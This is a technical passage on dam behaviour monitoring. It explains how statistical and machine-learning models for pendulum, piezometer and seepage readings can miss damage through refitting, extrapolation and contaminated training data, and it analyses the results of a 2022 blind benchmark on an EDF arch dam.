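Engineers typically revise behaviour models once a year, when they update the dam's safety report. They have good reason to include the latest data, which best represent how the dam behaves now. But if damage is already under way, the refitted model can predict its effects as normal behaviour.

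Suppose damage moves a point on the dam 0.5 mm further downstream each year. The residual's standard deviation is 1 mm and the alarm threshold is 3 mm. If the engineer fitted the model before the drift began and hasn't refitted it, the average residual reaches 2 mm after four years, when about one in six residuals exceeds the threshold. After six years the average reaches 3 mm and half the residuals exceed the threshold. An engineer who dismisses isolated alarms may take about six years to respond.

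Now suppose the engineer refits the model every January, and each new fit absorbs all the drift so far. The average residual starts the year near zero and reaches only 0.5 mm by December. With daily readings, the residual will exceed the threshold about 1.4 times a year, compared with once a year on a sound dam, and nobody is likely to notice the difference. After ten years the point will have moved 5 mm without causing a lasting alarm.

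How much drift a new fit absorbs depends on the model. A time term like the one in HST can fit a steady drift completely and project it into the next year. A model with no time input fits the average position over its training period. If that period starts when the drift does, the model absorbs about half the drift, and the average residual takes twelve years instead of six to reach 3 mm. Some systems also recalculate the threshold from recent residuals, which carries a similar risk because growing residuals can shift or widen the band.

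Short tests can miss this problem. In the 2017 study, Salazar and colleagues added drifts of 0.5, 1 and 2 mm a year to the simulated readings but limited each abnormal period to one year, so their results do not show what happens when an engineer refits the model to several years of drift.

One safeguard is to keep the original model running alongside the updated one and to set limits on both the current residual and the total drift since a fixed date. The original model's residual will include harmless creep, so an engineer still has to judge whether ageing explains it.

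### Detectors that read many instruments together

Setting a separate threshold for each instrument can miss patterns across instruments. If part of a dam slides, several pendulums may each move by one and a half standard deviations. None of these movements would trigger an alarm alone, but the combination might be very unlikely on a sound dam. Researchers have built detectors for such patterns. The tests described here used simulated damage or artificial measurement errors because records from damaged dams are scarce.

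The simplest approach is to predict each instrument's reading partly from those of its neighbours. Such a model could miss damage that moves all the instruments together, but it did well in the 2017 tests by Salazar and colleagues. They simulated a slip of 1 or 2 mm at the left end of La Baells. The model with neighbouring displacements among its inputs detected the slip almost perfectly, while the model with only external inputs took about two months to detect it on the less affected instruments. The slip moved one side of the dam much more than the other, which changed the usual relations between instruments. But the abnormal inputs spoiled the predictions for the unaffected side, where about half the normal readings caused alarms. The researchers largely solved this problem by removing the suspect instruments from the inputs and refitting the model.

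A classifier assigns a whole set of readings to a category, such as "normal" or "cracked". Salazar, Conde and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection in Dam Behaviour with Machine Learning Classification Models*, tested classifiers on an 81-metre Spanish arch dam with 28 measuring points along seven pendulums. They simulated all the damage by running a finite element model through five years of recorded water levels and air temperatures, once for the intact dam and once for each of seven cracks. They added random noise to imitate measurement errors, trained the classifiers on the first three years and tested them on the fourth.

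When the training data included all seven cracks, the best classifier confused the cracked and intact dam on only 10 of 2,920 simulated days. But an owner cannot know in advance which crack a dam will develop, so classifiers were also trained on four of the cracks and tested on the other three. In that test, a random forest missed 332 of 1,095 cracked days (30%), including 48% of the days with one of the cracks.

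A one-class classifier trains only on normal readings and flags anything outside the boundary it learns around them. In this test it missed 364 of 2,555 cracked days (14%) and gave false alarms on 19 of 365 intact days (5%). It detected two of the cracks every day but missed the hardest crack on 32% of days. It did not identify the type of damage. Only 3 of the 19 false alarms came directly after another false alarm, so requiring two flagged days in a row before raising an alarm would have removed most of them.

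These results probably overstate how well the one-class method performs. Salazar and colleagues chose its settings by checking how well it recognised simulated cracks, including those in the test year. An owner without damage data could not do this. They also reserved the fifth year for a final check, but the counts they report for it are identical to the test-year counts for every crack, so they do not appear to be independent evidence.

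The test also contained seven days with cracks for every day without them, whereas damage to real dams is rare. If a dam were damaged on one day in 1,000, the same error rates would produce about 52 false alarms for each damaged day, and only about one alarm in 60 would be genuine.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the readings from them. After training on data from a sound dam, it should reconstruct normal combinations of readings well and abnormal ones badly. Nogara and Salazar gave theirs all the displacements measured at one time. They examined the reconstruction error at each instrument instead of adding the errors together, because a total can hide a local change. According to Nogara and Bolzon, this improved sensitivity and helped locate the damage. All the validation data, including the damage, came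 from finite element simulations.

Shu and colleagues designed an autoencoder that also uses the order of the readings in time and a graph of the relations between instruments. They tested it on inserted measurement errors, which were isolated or short-lived offsets, but not on structural damage. Nogara and Bolzon report that 99.6% of the detector's alarms were correct (a precision of 0.996) and that it found 48% of the anomalies (a recall of 0.48). Similar methods had recalls of only 0.24 to 0.36, but the researchers set the methods' thresholds in different ways, which makes the comparison less reliable.

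In *Vibration-Based Structural Health Monitoring of a Concrete Dam Using Autoencoder Networks*, Pirrò and Gentile (2025) added the effects of simulated damage to real vibration measurements from Baixo Sabor, which is somewhat closer to field conditions. They report excellent detection and location of the damage. Real measurements include noise and weather effects that a simulation may lack, but the researchers still had to assume what form the damage would take.

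A Siamese network compares two sets of readings by passing both through the same neural network. It is trained to produce similar outputs for similar sets and different outputs for different ones, so the distance between the outputs measures abnormality. Tutivén and colleagues trained one on readings from a simulated cracked dam. Nogara and Bolzon report accuracy close to 100% in most cases and about 94% in the hardest, and better results than older classifiers on cracks missing from the training data. But the method needs labelled examples of normal and abnormal behaviour, which an owner would usually have to simulate.

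### A faulty sensor, an unusual load or a damaged dam

A faulty pendulum, an unusual load or damage to the dam can each produce the same 3 mm residual. Bolzon and Nogara consider automatically distinguishing instrument errors from physical damage an unsolved problem.

A technician can check the sensor by repeating the reading by hand or measuring the same movement with another instrument. A sensor fault usually affects one device, while serious structural damage should affect several. Salazar and colleagues therefore see an advantage in joint classifiers, which should classify an isolated measurement error as normal. This could be dangerous if the damage is local and only one instrument is near it, so a large residual at only one instrument still needs a repeat reading.

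An engineer can check for an unusual load by comparing the water level and temperature with those in the training data. Each may be within its past range even though the combination is new, such as a low reservoir in hot weather. In 2017, Salazar and colleagues plotted past combinations and flagged new ones that fell outside the area those points covered. This removed 27% of false alarms from the model with external inputs and 45% from the model that also used neighbouring instruments.

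Engineers can check a machine-learning prediction against a finite element model. Bolzon and Nogara describe a real dam that experienced an unusual combination of temperature and water level in summer 2022. A finite element model predicted the dam's displacement more reliably than a boosted-tree model, although the boosted-tree model had closely matched earlier readings. If the measurements agree with a well-tested finite element model but not with the machine-learning prediction, the prediction is probably wrong. Engineers still need to investigate after finding an unusual load, because it can also damage the dam.

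Engineers can also check whether the residual disappears when the load returns to normal, but some cracks affect the readings only under certain loads. In the 2021 simulations by Salazar and colleagues, a crack at the upstream base opened under combined water pressure and cold, causing large displacements. A crack at the downstream base stayed closed most of the time and barely changed the readings. A residual that disappears as the reservoir falls may therefore come from a crack that has closed.

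Damage is the more likely explanation when a repeat reading confirms the residual, the dam has been under similar loads before, and other observations fit the same failure mode. For example, if the rock at the left end of a dam has slipped, the pendulums on that side should deviate most from the predictions, and an inspector may find fresh cracks or new seepage nearby.

Some damage produces no useful residual. Bolzon and Nogara describe a simulation of Tsankov Kamak, an arch dam in Bulgaria, in which the friction in one joint suddenly dropped. The displacement of a nearby point on the crest barely changed, so no threshold on that displacement would have revealed the damage. Sliding between neighbouring blocks can show the damage more clearly, depending on where the joint and the instrument are. But blocks typically move only a few millimetres or less relative to each other, and measurement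 error can mask the first signs of damage. If a joint could plausibly fail, a precise gauge across it may be more useful than a better model of crest displacement.

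## Predictions outside the range of the training data

A large residual may only mean that the water level or the weather is unlike anything in the model's training data. Engineers call prediction for such conditions extrapolation. It includes predictions for water levels higher or lower than any on record, and for new combinations of familiar values, such as a full reservoir in a very cold week. Extrapolated predictions lack the nearby readings that support predictions within the record, so they depend on the shape of the formula. Models that agree closely within the record can therefore disagree badly beyond it.

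### What different models predict beyond the record

Suppose the water behind a dam has never risen above 237 m, and a flood raises it to 239 m. At 237 m, the dam has usually been 14 mm downstream of its reference position. If the dam is sound, it will be 16 mm downstream at 239 m.

In a regression tree, the top group might contain every reading taken with the water above 236 m. The tree would then predict the same 14 mm for water at 237 m, 239 m or 250 m. Random forests and boosted trees level off in the same way, because they average or add up many such trees. The sound dam now has a residual of 2 mm. An engineer who knows how trees behave may discount this residual, but the model doesn't show by how much.

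A polynomial, such as the water term in the HST model, keeps changing beyond the record and may swing away from the dam's true response. Take two fourth-degree curves fitted to a record that runs from 197 m to 237 m, and suppose they never differ by more than 0.5 mm within it. The largest possible difference above 237 m is then

$$0.5\,(8x^4 - 8x^2 + 1)\ \text{mm}, \qquad x = \frac{h-217}{20}$$

where $h$ is the water level in metres. This comes to 1.5 mm at 239 m and 3 mm at 241 m. The readings give no reason to prefer one curve to the other.

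The prediction of a neural network built from S-shaped functions eventually levels off, because each function approaches a fixed limit. Just beyond the record, however, it may rise, fall or stay flat. Training reduces the error only at recorded conditions, so the prediction at 239 m can depend on chance details such as the random starting weights. Two networks that both predict 14 mm at 237 m might predict 15 mm and 19 mm at 239 m.

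Every forecast extrapolates in time. A model with a straight-line time term will continue an old trend indefinitely, while a tree with the date among its inputs will treat all later dates like the last ones in its training data. Neither approach is safe to rely on if the dam's ageing speeds up or stops.

### Why dangerous loads are usually missing from the record

Most dams have only a few decades of instrument readings, but engineers design them for floods too rare to be likely in a record that short. A flood with a 1-in-1,000 chance in any year has about a 1% chance of appearing in a 13-year record and about a 5% chance in a 50-year one. Operators also try to keep the reservoir within its normal range, so there are few readings near the extremes. If a load damages a dam and the owner repairs or strengthens it, the earlier readings no longer describe the structure. At a new dam, predictions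 for every metre of the first filling are extrapolations, and dams fail most often at this age.

Predictions can fail when each input is well within its recorded range but the combination is unusual. In the *16th International Benchmark Workshop on Numerical Analysis of Dams* (2024), the proceedings of a 2022 meeting published by Slovenia's national committee on large dams (SLOCOLD), engineers from the French firm Artelia found that readings from three instruments on an arch dam had left their warning bands in February and March 2005. They suggested that an unusually cold winter had coincided with high water. The dam had experienced cold winters and high water before, but the HST model has no term for their combined effect.

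Past records may also become less useful for predicting a dam's behavior. Nogara and Bolzon note that climate change is altering water loads and temperatures, which makes a dam's response more uncertain. Models that forecast river inflow have a similar problem with record floods, which fall outside the range of their training data.

### A blind test on a French arch dam

The ICOLD benchmark at the 2022 meeting included several of the models described earlier. The organisers used an unnamed arch dam owned by EDF in the south of France. The dam is 45 m high and thin, tapering from 6 m thick at the base to 2 m at the crest. Heights at the site use an arbitrary scale, on which the dam's toe is at 196 m, the normal water level at 237 m and the crest at 239 m.

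Teams received readings from 2000 to 2012 to calibrate their models. The main pendulum measured how far the top of the dam moved relative to its toe, and another pendulum measured movement in the rock below. The data also included readings from a gauge at the joint between concrete and rock, two piezometers and a seepage weir. Technicians read each instrument about every week and a half, and the main pendulum had 703 readings.

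The teams then predicted the readings for January to June 2013 and for July 2013 to December 2017 without seeing the measurements. They had the actual water levels, air temperatures and rainfall for both periods, so the test measured errors in the behaviour models, not in weather forecasts. Eighteen teams from 12 countries took part, some with several models, and the results table compares 22 sets of pendulum predictions. Two entries, A10 and A16, came from organisers of the exercise and may have been less strictly blind.

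The results table labels each entry as machine learning, finite element, analytical or a mixture. "Analytical" means a statistical model, such as HST, in which the analyst chooses the form of the equation in advance.

### Six familiar months

In early 2013 the reservoir fell and rose much as it had in earlier years, and temperatures stayed within their recorded range. Most models did well. The median of their mean absolute errors was close to 2 mm for the main pendulum, about a tenth of the range of the readings, and 0.43 mm for the pendulum in the rock.

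The type of model made little difference at the top of the ranking. The most accurate entry for the main pendulum, A03, combined a polynomial with boosted trees and had an error of 1.05 mm. Two analytical models and a boosted-tree model tied at 1.15 mm. The three pure finite element models had errors of 3.3 to 3.8 mm. For the joint gauge, the best entry's error was 0.06 mm, smaller than the gauge's accuracy of 0.1 mm.

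### When the reservoir emptied

The longer test began under similar conditions. Then, from January to April 2016, the reservoir stood below the toe of the dam and fell as low as 164 m. *Displacements prediction of an arch dam* (Rosin-Corre and Noret, 2022) gives 181.9 m as the lowest level between 1995 and 2012. The reservoir's highest level in 2016 was also about 10 m below the lowest annual peak in the calibration record, and its highest level in 2017 was about 5 m below that peak. Summer heat therefore coincided with unusually low water in both years.

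The table shows the mean absolute errors of ten entries for the main pendulum, ordered by error in the long test. The last two columns give the share of readings that fell inside each entry's warning band.

| Entry | Label and method | Short-test error | Long-test error | In band, short | In band, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A04 | Machine learning: a variant of a neural network | 1.43 mm | 1.65 mm | 89% | 87% |
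| A02 | Hybrid: finite element results fed to an LSTM | 1.67 mm | 2.01 mm | 89% | 81% |
| A01 | Analytical: functions chosen on physical grounds | 1.15 mm | 2.06 mm | 100% | 96% |
| A10 | Machine learning: boosted trees | 1.15 mm | 2.15 mm | 100% | 93% |
| A05 | Machine learning: Bayesian time-series model and LSTM | 1.32 mm | 2.19 mm | 100% | 97% |
| A08 | Hybrid: HST with a finite element temperature term | 2.29 mm | 2.19 mm | 100% | 100% |
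| A03 | Machine learning: polynomial and boosted trees | 1.05 mm | 2.93 mm | 89% | 66% |
| A11 | Machine learning: support vector machine | 1.78 mm | 4.8 mm | 89% | 64% |
| A16 | Analytical: HST with air temperature | 1.5 mm | 6.01 mm | 100% | 79% |
| A09 | Analytical: linear regression and a seasonal time-series model | 2.39 mm | 11.2 mm | 100% | 31% |

Across all 22 entries, the median error rose only from about 1.8 to 2.5 mm, so most of the models did not fail when they extrapolated. But a good result in the short test did not reliably carry over to the long one. A03 dropped from first place to fifteenth. A16 was the best entry for the joint gauge in 2013, but its error there grew from 0.06 to 0.41 mm.

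A model could also predict one instrument well and another poorly. A04 had the smallest long-test error at the main pendulum, but its error at the pendulum in the rock rose from 0.29 to 1.42 mm, and its warning band there contained only 17% of the readings.

The two largest errors came from simple statistical models, so poor extrapolation is not limited to machine learning. A16 was the extended HST model from Simon of EDF. A09 came from engineers at the Italian power company Enel, who averaged a linear regression with a seasonal time-series model, which predicts a measurement from its own past values and yearly pattern. They normally use this method over a single yearly cycle, but the test required predictions for four and a half years. A09's predictions went wrong after mid-2015, before the reservoir emptied, so the long forecasting period probably contributed to the error.

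Rosin-Corre and Noret's own HST-type model shows how a polynomial can fail in a drawdown. In their published formula, the water's effect on the main pendulum, in millimetres, is

$$-76.06\,Z + 47.17\,Z^2, \qquad Z = \frac{237-h}{45}$$

The formula gives zero when the water is at 237 m. As the reservoir falls, the predicted position moves upstream, as it should, until it reaches −31 mm at about 201 m. Below that level the curve reverses, and at 164 m it gives +0.7 mm, which would put the dam in almost the same position with no water against it as with a full reservoir. Rosin-Corre and Noret prevented this by entering 194 m whenever the water was below that level, since water below the foundation does not press on the dam. The Artelia team used a similar minimum of 185 m, and the errors of its two HST-type models rose by only about 1 mm. A reversal of this kind may have contributed to A16's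 error.

A tree model's predictions level off outside the range of its training data, which happened to suit this drawdown. Once the water is below the toe, a further fall does not change the pressure on the dam, so a constant water effect is roughly right. The A10 team also set a floor of 195 m, and its boosted trees followed most of the unusual period well. In a flood, levelling off would be a disadvantage because each additional metre of water increases the load.

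Finite element models were less accurate overall but more consistent. All 14 entries without a finite element component had larger errors at the main pendulum in the long test than in the short one. Of the eight entries that included one, alone or in a hybrid, four had smaller errors in the long test. Those four had errors of 2.3 to 6.3 mm in the short test, so they had more room to improve. Still, the pattern fits the summer 2022 case described earlier, where a finite element model did better than boosted trees.

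### How the warning bands performed

The teams also submitted upper and lower warning thresholds, most of them two to three standard deviations from the prediction. EDF reported no relevant safety problem in either period, so the organisers counted readings outside the thresholds as false alarms, unless the next reading was back within them.

In the short test, 12 of the 22 entries had bands that contained every reading from the main pendulum. In the long test, the organisers counted only 7 of 22 with more than 95% of the readings inside, though their results table shows six above 95% and another at 94%. Three entries should not count as failures, because one supplied no bands and the organisers could not evaluate the bands for Artelia's two HST-type models, which Artelia had calculated on a different basis.

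A perfect score in the short test is weaker evidence than it appears, because the six months contained only about 17 readings. If the readings were independent, a band that truly covers 90% of them would contain all 17 about one time in six, and ignoring isolated misses makes a perfect score even more likely. A09's band contained every reading in early 2013 but missed more than 100 of the roughly 155 readings in the long test. An operator relying on it would have received false alarms for much of two years.

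Wide prediction bands contained more of the readings. A08 was the only entry whose bands contained over 95% of the readings for all six instruments in both periods, although its predictions were not among the most accurate. For one piezometer, its band was as wide as the full range of the readings. The bands that passed the long test at the main pendulum were more useful because they covered 30% to 50% of the range.

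The organisers consider the short test more relevant to practice because models are usually refitted every year. Refitting helps with slow changes and with forecasts that reach too far ahead, and it might have corrected A09's predictions. It would have helped less with the drawdown, because a model refitted on 1 January 2016 would still have had no readings with the water at 164 m. Similarly, a model refitted a week before a record flood would have no readings from a flood that large.

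### Seepage that no model predicted

None of the seven seepage entries predicted the high flows correctly. In early 2013 all seven predicted less water than the weir measured. In the long test, A10 and A11, the two machine-learning entries with the lowest errors apart from A08's, missed most of the readings above 10 litres a minute. Their average errors of 2.4 and 2.2 litres a minute looked acceptable because flows were low most of the time. The organisers judged the models useless for detecting anomalies, since engineers would most want to recognise high flows.

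This failure had already appeared under loads within the range of the training data, so extrapolation does not explain it. The organisers concluded that the inputs lacked something important. Rainfall was an obvious candidate, but teams that tried data from the gauge, which was 5 km away, gained little. Readings taken every week and a half may also be too infrequent to capture short bursts of flow. The Artelia team could explain only about half the variation in seepage and decided not to submit a prediction, which was arguably more useful to an owner than a prediction with a misleadingly low average error.

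### What the organisers concluded

No method was best for every instrument and period. SLOCOLD records the organisers' conclusion that various methods can be equally useful if people apply them correctly. They add that nobody should use any model without experienced engineers who understand both dams in general and the dam in question.

The details of the test partly support this. Someone had to know that water below the toe no longer loads the dam before setting a floor on the water level. Engineers also had to interpret a change in the readings. The A10 team found a shift in one piezometer's readings in 2012, and EDF's safety report confirmed it, but EDF could not say whether the sensor was at fault or the benefit of cleaning the drains in 2008 had worn off.

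But the benchmark did not measure how much experienced engineers add. The organisers describe the participants as highly skilled professionals, and there was no comparison group without such people. Experience did not prevent large errors, since A16 came from the dam owner's own specialist. The teams' confidence in their results averaged 60%, which suggests that many knew how uncertain their predictions were.

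The results also come from one thin, well-instrumented arch dam, so they have little bearing on embankments. The data were unusually clean. Malm, Hellgren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Behaviour prediction of a concrete arch dam* that EDF checks readings automatically within 48 hours, repeats suspicious ones and stores only those it considers valid. A model in daily use would have to deal with bad readings as they arrive.

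Because the dam was apparently undamaged, the test could count false alarms but not missed damage, so an infinitely wide band would have earned a perfect score. Readings from the pendulum in the rock make the absence of damage slightly uncertain. After October 2016, the four most accurate models all predicted higher values than the pendulum recorded, and the organisers thought the dam's behaviour might have changed. The readings stayed within the bands that passed the test, so nobody can tell from this exercise whether the models shared an error or had detected a real change.

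The benchmark tested models under an unusual condition, with most of the load removed, so it is unsuitable for judging safety in a flood. The recorded water level peaked at 235.1 m between 1995 and 2012, and later annual peaks were no higher. The benchmark therefore contains no readings at the normal level of 237 m or at the crest. A model that passed could still fail when the load rises above its previous maximum.

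### Recognising extrapolation in advance

An operator knows the water level and air temperature before comparing a pendulum reading with its prediction, so software can first check whether the training data included similar conditions. In *Prediction of Dam Behavior Based on Machine Learning Methods*, Alocén, Fernández-Centeno and Toledo, one of the benchmark teams, compared new days with whole training years. They put the most important inputs on a common scale and combined them into a few summary variables that kept 90% of the inputs' variation. They then averaged these variables over each training year and used a new day's distance from those averages to measure how unusual its conditions were.

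The years 2016 and 2017 came out as the most unusual, and Alocén and colleagues, who submitted entry A11, warned before the results were known that their errors might rise. Their error at the main pendulum did rise, from 1.78 to 4.8 mm. They had not allowed for this in their alarm limits, which stayed at 3.7 mm either side of the prediction in every year, and more than a third of the long-test readings fell outside them.

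Ordinary testing had not revealed the problem. The team had chosen its support vector machine by cross-validation, leaving out one year at a time, fitting the model to the others and predicting the missing year. Its root mean square error was 1.79 mm, the lowest of seven methods. But none of the years left out resembled 2016, so the test measured only how well the model predicted typical years.

Expert judgement about unfamiliar loads can also be wrong. The A01 team wrote that a finite element model is necessary when the forecast period contains loads the dam has never experienced, and judged that this period contained none. The reservoir then fell 18 m below its recorded minimum. The team's predictions remained good, but its reason for using past data alone was wrong. Rosin-Corre and Noret judged their LSTM's predictions for 2016 and 2017 more realistic than those of their HST-type model,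 but noted that only the actual readings could confirm this. The LSTM's error rose from 1.8 to 2.67 mm, slightly worse than the median entry. They did not enter the HST-type model, so the benchmark results cannot show which model was better.

Engineers can also check a prediction by training the same network several times and comparing the results. Rosin-Corre and Noret trained their network ten times on different random samples of the data and averaged the predictions. The average is steadier than a single run, but it does not show how much the runs disagree. Wide disagreement would be a sign that the data do not determine the answer. Close agreement is weaker evidence that the prediction is right, because all ten networks may level off at the same wrong value.

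If the highest water level in a dam's record is 237 m, engineers can run a finite element model for 239 m at several temperatures before a flood arrives and keep the results with the emergency plan. When the water passes 237 m, the software should mark its prediction as extrapolated, and the engineer can compare the pendulum reading with the prepared results rather than with the prediction.

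## Errors and gaps in the training data

A model can also fail under familiar conditions if its training data contain wrong readings. Fitting treats every number in the record as information about the dam, including those from a worn instrument or a typing mistake. The benchmark teams largely avoided this problem because EDF had already cleaned the data.

### Faulty sensors and misread values

An instrument drifts when its readings slowly move away from the true value. Suppose a piezometer reads 0.1 m higher each year although the water pressure hasn't changed. If the drift starts after the training period, the residual grows and eventually causes a false alarm. If the drift starts during the training period, a model with a time term will fit it as ageing of the dam and extrapolate it. When a technician replaces the piezometer, the readings return to their true level and fall well below the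 predictions, although nothing has happened to the dam.

A dead sensor is easy to spot if it returns nothing, but some faulty sensors keep returning the same value. That value can look plausible for weeks while the reservoir is steady. The water-level sensor matters most because almost every behaviour model uses the level as an input, so one fault there can spoil the predictions for all the other instruments. (Loose water-level sensors also contributed to the failure of the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri in 2005.)

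Electrical noise can corrupt readings from a working sensor, such as a vibrating-wire piezometer, which measures pressure through the frequency at which a stretched wire vibrates. *A Closer Look*, by the monitoring equipment seller Campbell Scientific, describes a dam whose owner thought electrical surges had damaged its piezometers and planned to replace them. The company says its engineers tested every sensor and traced the bad readings to interference from power lines that had been relocated nearby. It also says the owner saved more than $1 million by keeping the sensors. The owner bought the company's data loggers instead, so the account is partly an advertisement, but the diagnosis is plausible.

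People also misread dials, swap digits or write a value against the wrong instrument. In a long record, a few such errors barely change the fitted prediction, but they can widen the alarm limits considerably. For example, if the residuals of 500 readings have a standard deviation of 1 mm, and ten of those readings are then recorded wrongly by 10 mm, five too high and five too low, the standard deviation rises to about 1.7 mm. A threshold of three standard deviations then grows from 3 mm to 5.2 mm.

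Deleting every extreme value from the training data would remove errors but also some of the most important readings. One benchmark team found two seepage readings above 25 litres a minute at the EDF dam between December 2008 and March 2009 and treated them as outliers. An isolated high reading may be a measurement error at the weir or a real burst of water, and the seepage models failed to predict high flows.

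### Replaced instruments and changed reference points

A new instrument rarely starts from the same zero as the old one. Suppose a technician replaces a pendulum's reading device halfway through a ten-year record, and every later reading is 2 mm higher. A model with a straight-line time term cannot fit this step, so its least-squares fit includes a steady movement of 0.3 mm a year that never happened. Five years after the end of the record, the model predicts a position 2 mm further downstream than the new device will show if the dam is sound. Real damage that moved the dam downstream at 0.3 mm a year would produce no residual on average.

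A tree-based model with the date among its inputs can split the record at the point when an instrument was replaced and fit the readings before and after it well. It would do the same if the rock under the dam had suddenly shifted by 2 mm. The fit doesn't show which of these happened, so somebody has to check the maintenance records.

Similar steps appear in the data when surveyors change the datum, the reference point from which they measure heights. If an owner converts the reservoir levels to a new datum but not the piezometer levels, the apparent difference between them changes suddenly. EDF avoided this in the benchmark by giving the reservoir, pendulum and piezometer levels on a common scale.

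### Gaps, irregular readings and distant weather stations

Gaps do the most harm when they have the same cause as the conditions an engineer wants to study. A storm may bring the highest water level of the decade and also cut power to the logger that would have recorded it. The model is then trained without readings from the event, although the archive may look almost complete.

Converting readings to evenly spaced data can add values that nobody measured. At the EDF dam, technicians read most of the instruments at irregular intervals. The Enel team's seasonal time-series method requires a constant interval, so the team used interpolation to convert the record to weekly values. Interpolation smooths the data, which can make alarm limits too narrow. If two readings have independent errors of the same size, a value interpolated halfway between them has about 30% less random error than either.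 Linear interpolation also misses anything brief that happened between readings.

HST and tree-based models can use irregular readings directly, but they give more weight to periods with more readings. If an owner replaces monthly hand readings with an hourly logger, ten years of the old record contain 120 readings and one year of the new record contains 8,760. Unless the analyst thins or reweights the data, that year will dominate the fit, even if its weather was unusual.

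Weather data often come from somewhere else. Nobody measured the air temperature at the EDF dam, which stands about 2,000 m above sea level. SLOCOLD's proceedings describe two substitutes, one from a station 50 km away at a different altitude and another interpolated from several stations with a correction for altitude. A constant difference between the station and the dam does little harm, because the fit can absorb it. Differences that change from day to day are worse, as they make the dam appear less sensitive to temperature than it is. For example, suppose the true temperature has a standard deviation of 8 °C and the substitute adds independent errors of 3 °C. In a simple regression, the fitted response to temperature will be

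$$\frac{8^2}{8^2+3^2} \approx 0.88$$

of the true response, so the model will predict too little movement in a heat wave.

The benchmark teams handled this differently. Jellouli and Dufour, who submitted entry A01, used the interpolated temperature and added between 2 °C in winter and 8 °C in summer to account for the sun warming the concrete. The A10 team used the distant station. Enel's engineers relied on the time of year instead, because they thought both temperature sources would miss local peaks. Among the six teams that predicted every instrument, A10 and A01 ranked first and second for accuracy, so neither source was clearly better at this dam.

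### How a leak and a drain cleaning split one record

At the EDF dam, a physical change also divided the record of PZCB3, a piezometer that measures water pressure where the concrete meets the rock. Its standpipe leaked in 2008, and EDF removed the readings from 5 February to 10 September. Workers cleaned the dam's drains that September. Clean drains relieve pressure, so the same reservoir level produced lower readings afterwards.

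A model that ignores the drain cleaning will average the two periods, predicting too little pressure before the cleaning and too much after it. The second error is dangerous because, if the drains clog again, the readings can rise part of the way without exceeding the model's prediction.

PZCB3 has no readings from the months between the start of the leak and the cleaning of the drains, when the change happened, so its record alone cannot show how much of the change came from the leak and how much from the cleaning. A neighbouring piezometer, PZCB2, kept working and its readings also fell, which suggests that the pressure really dropped.

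The benchmark teams made three different choices. Enel's engineers left PZCB3 out and predicted only PZCB2. Mata and Serra, who submitted entry A14, excluded the part of PZCB3's record that looked abnormal. Jellouli and Dufour kept the whole record and added a term for the drop. Leaving aside its dependence on the reservoir level, the term has the form

$$-A\left(1-e^{-k(t-t_0)}\right)$$

where $A$ is the eventual drop in pressure, $t_0$ is August 2008 and $k$ sets how quickly the drop occurs. For PZCB2, the fitted $k$ was 0.527 a year, which means that half the drop took about 16 months. The pressure there was still falling in 2012, so they recommended refitting the model every year until it settled. For PZCB3, $k$ was 1,344 a year, which would complete the drop in about a day. That figure has little physical meaning, because no readings exist from the weeks in which the drop supposedly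 happened. They also assumed that PZCB3's drop ended in July 2012, the year in which another team found its unexplained shift.

Discarding the old data is simpler and avoids guessing the shape of the change. But it would have left a little over four of PZCB3's 13 years of readings, covering a narrower range of water levels and weather, so more of the later predictions would have been extrapolations. Modelling the change keeps all the readings, but if the assumed date or shape is wrong, the fit may compensate by distorting the effects of water level and season. Giving older readings less weight is a compromise. Nogara and Bolzon describe neural networks with "forgetting mechanisms" that do this automatically, although such a network may also adapt to slow damage.

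The results do not show which choice is best. In the long test, the mean absolute errors for PZCB3 were 0.70 m (Jellouli and Dufour), 1.02 m (Mata and Serra) and 0.40 m (A10, using boosted trees). The teams also used different kinds of model, so the treatment of the 2008 change may explain only part of the difference.

### When the damage is already in the training data

If a dam was already deteriorating during the years used for training, the training data is contaminated and the model treats the damage as normal. Yearly refitting can cause this gradually, as described earlier, but the data for the first fit can also be contaminated.

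Suppose a sound embankment dam leaks 20 litres a minute at a certain water level, with a standard deviation of 1 litre. Internal erosion then begins and increases the leakage by 1 litre a minute each year. If an engineer uses a model fitted to data from before the erosion and sets the threshold at three standard deviations, the average residual will reach the threshold after three years.

Now suppose the owner starts using machine learning only after five years of erosion and trains the model on those five years, without the date as an input. The model predicts the average flow for the period, 22.5 litres a minute. The growing leak also spreads out the residuals and raises their standard deviation to about 1.76 litres:

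$$\sqrt{1^2 + \frac{5^2}{12}} \approx 1.76$$

The upper threshold is therefore 22.5 + 3 × 1.76, or about 27.8 litres a minute. The average flow will not reach it until almost eight years after the erosion began. With a straight-line time term in the model, the leak would stand out only if it accelerated.

Testing on held-back data may not expose the problem. If the analyst trains the model that has a time term on the first four years and tests it on the fifth, the model will predict the fifth year well because the erosion continued at the same rate. An accurate prediction shows that the dam is behaving as it did in the training years, which is reassuring only if the dam was sound during those years.

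The benchmark data may contain a mild case of this problem. The A05 team concluded that the behaviour of the pendulum in the rock had changed between February 2004 and 2007, in the middle of the training period. Jellouli and Dufour fitted a single model across those years. The change may have been harmless, but a model cannot determine whether it was, so engineers have to compare the training years with older evidence, such as design calculations, readings from the first filling and inspection reports. Some of that evidence may not exist for an old dam whose instruments were installed decades after construction.

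### Why there are so few records of damage

Records from a sound dam contain no examples of damage, even when they are free of errors. Nogara and Bolzon consider the scarcity of real monitoring data the main limitation of machine learning for dam instruments. Owners keep most records confidential, and the few public ones mainly cover normal operation. EDF released one of these public records for the benchmark but withheld the dam's name.

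Pooling more data would help less than it might in other fields. Dams rarely fail, and many of those that do are young or poorly instrumented. Each dam also has its own shape, foundation and set of instruments, so readings from a failing arch dam are little help in predicting what instruments in an embankment dam would show before it failed.

Researchers rely on substitutes for data on real dam damage. Nogara and Bolzon list 11 studies of methods that look for patterns across monitoring data, and they list none as using damage from a real dam. Four studies used simulated structural damage, five looked for measurement anomalies, and two grouped parts of a dam by their behaviour.

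As in the crack tests described earlier, an engineer can add damage to a finite element model of the undamaged dam and use the calculated readings as labelled training data. This can produce thousands of examples of how a crack that has never occurred would affect the readings under different loads.

But the examples cover only the failure modes that somebody thought to simulate. A classifier trained on them may do badly on anything else. The random forest described earlier, for example, missed 30% of the days with unfamiliar cracks. If the engineers overlooked a weak layer in the foundation, it will be missing from both the training data and the test data, so the test score won't reflect the omission. One-class methods avoid training on particular kinds of damage, but researchers still need simulated damage to test them.

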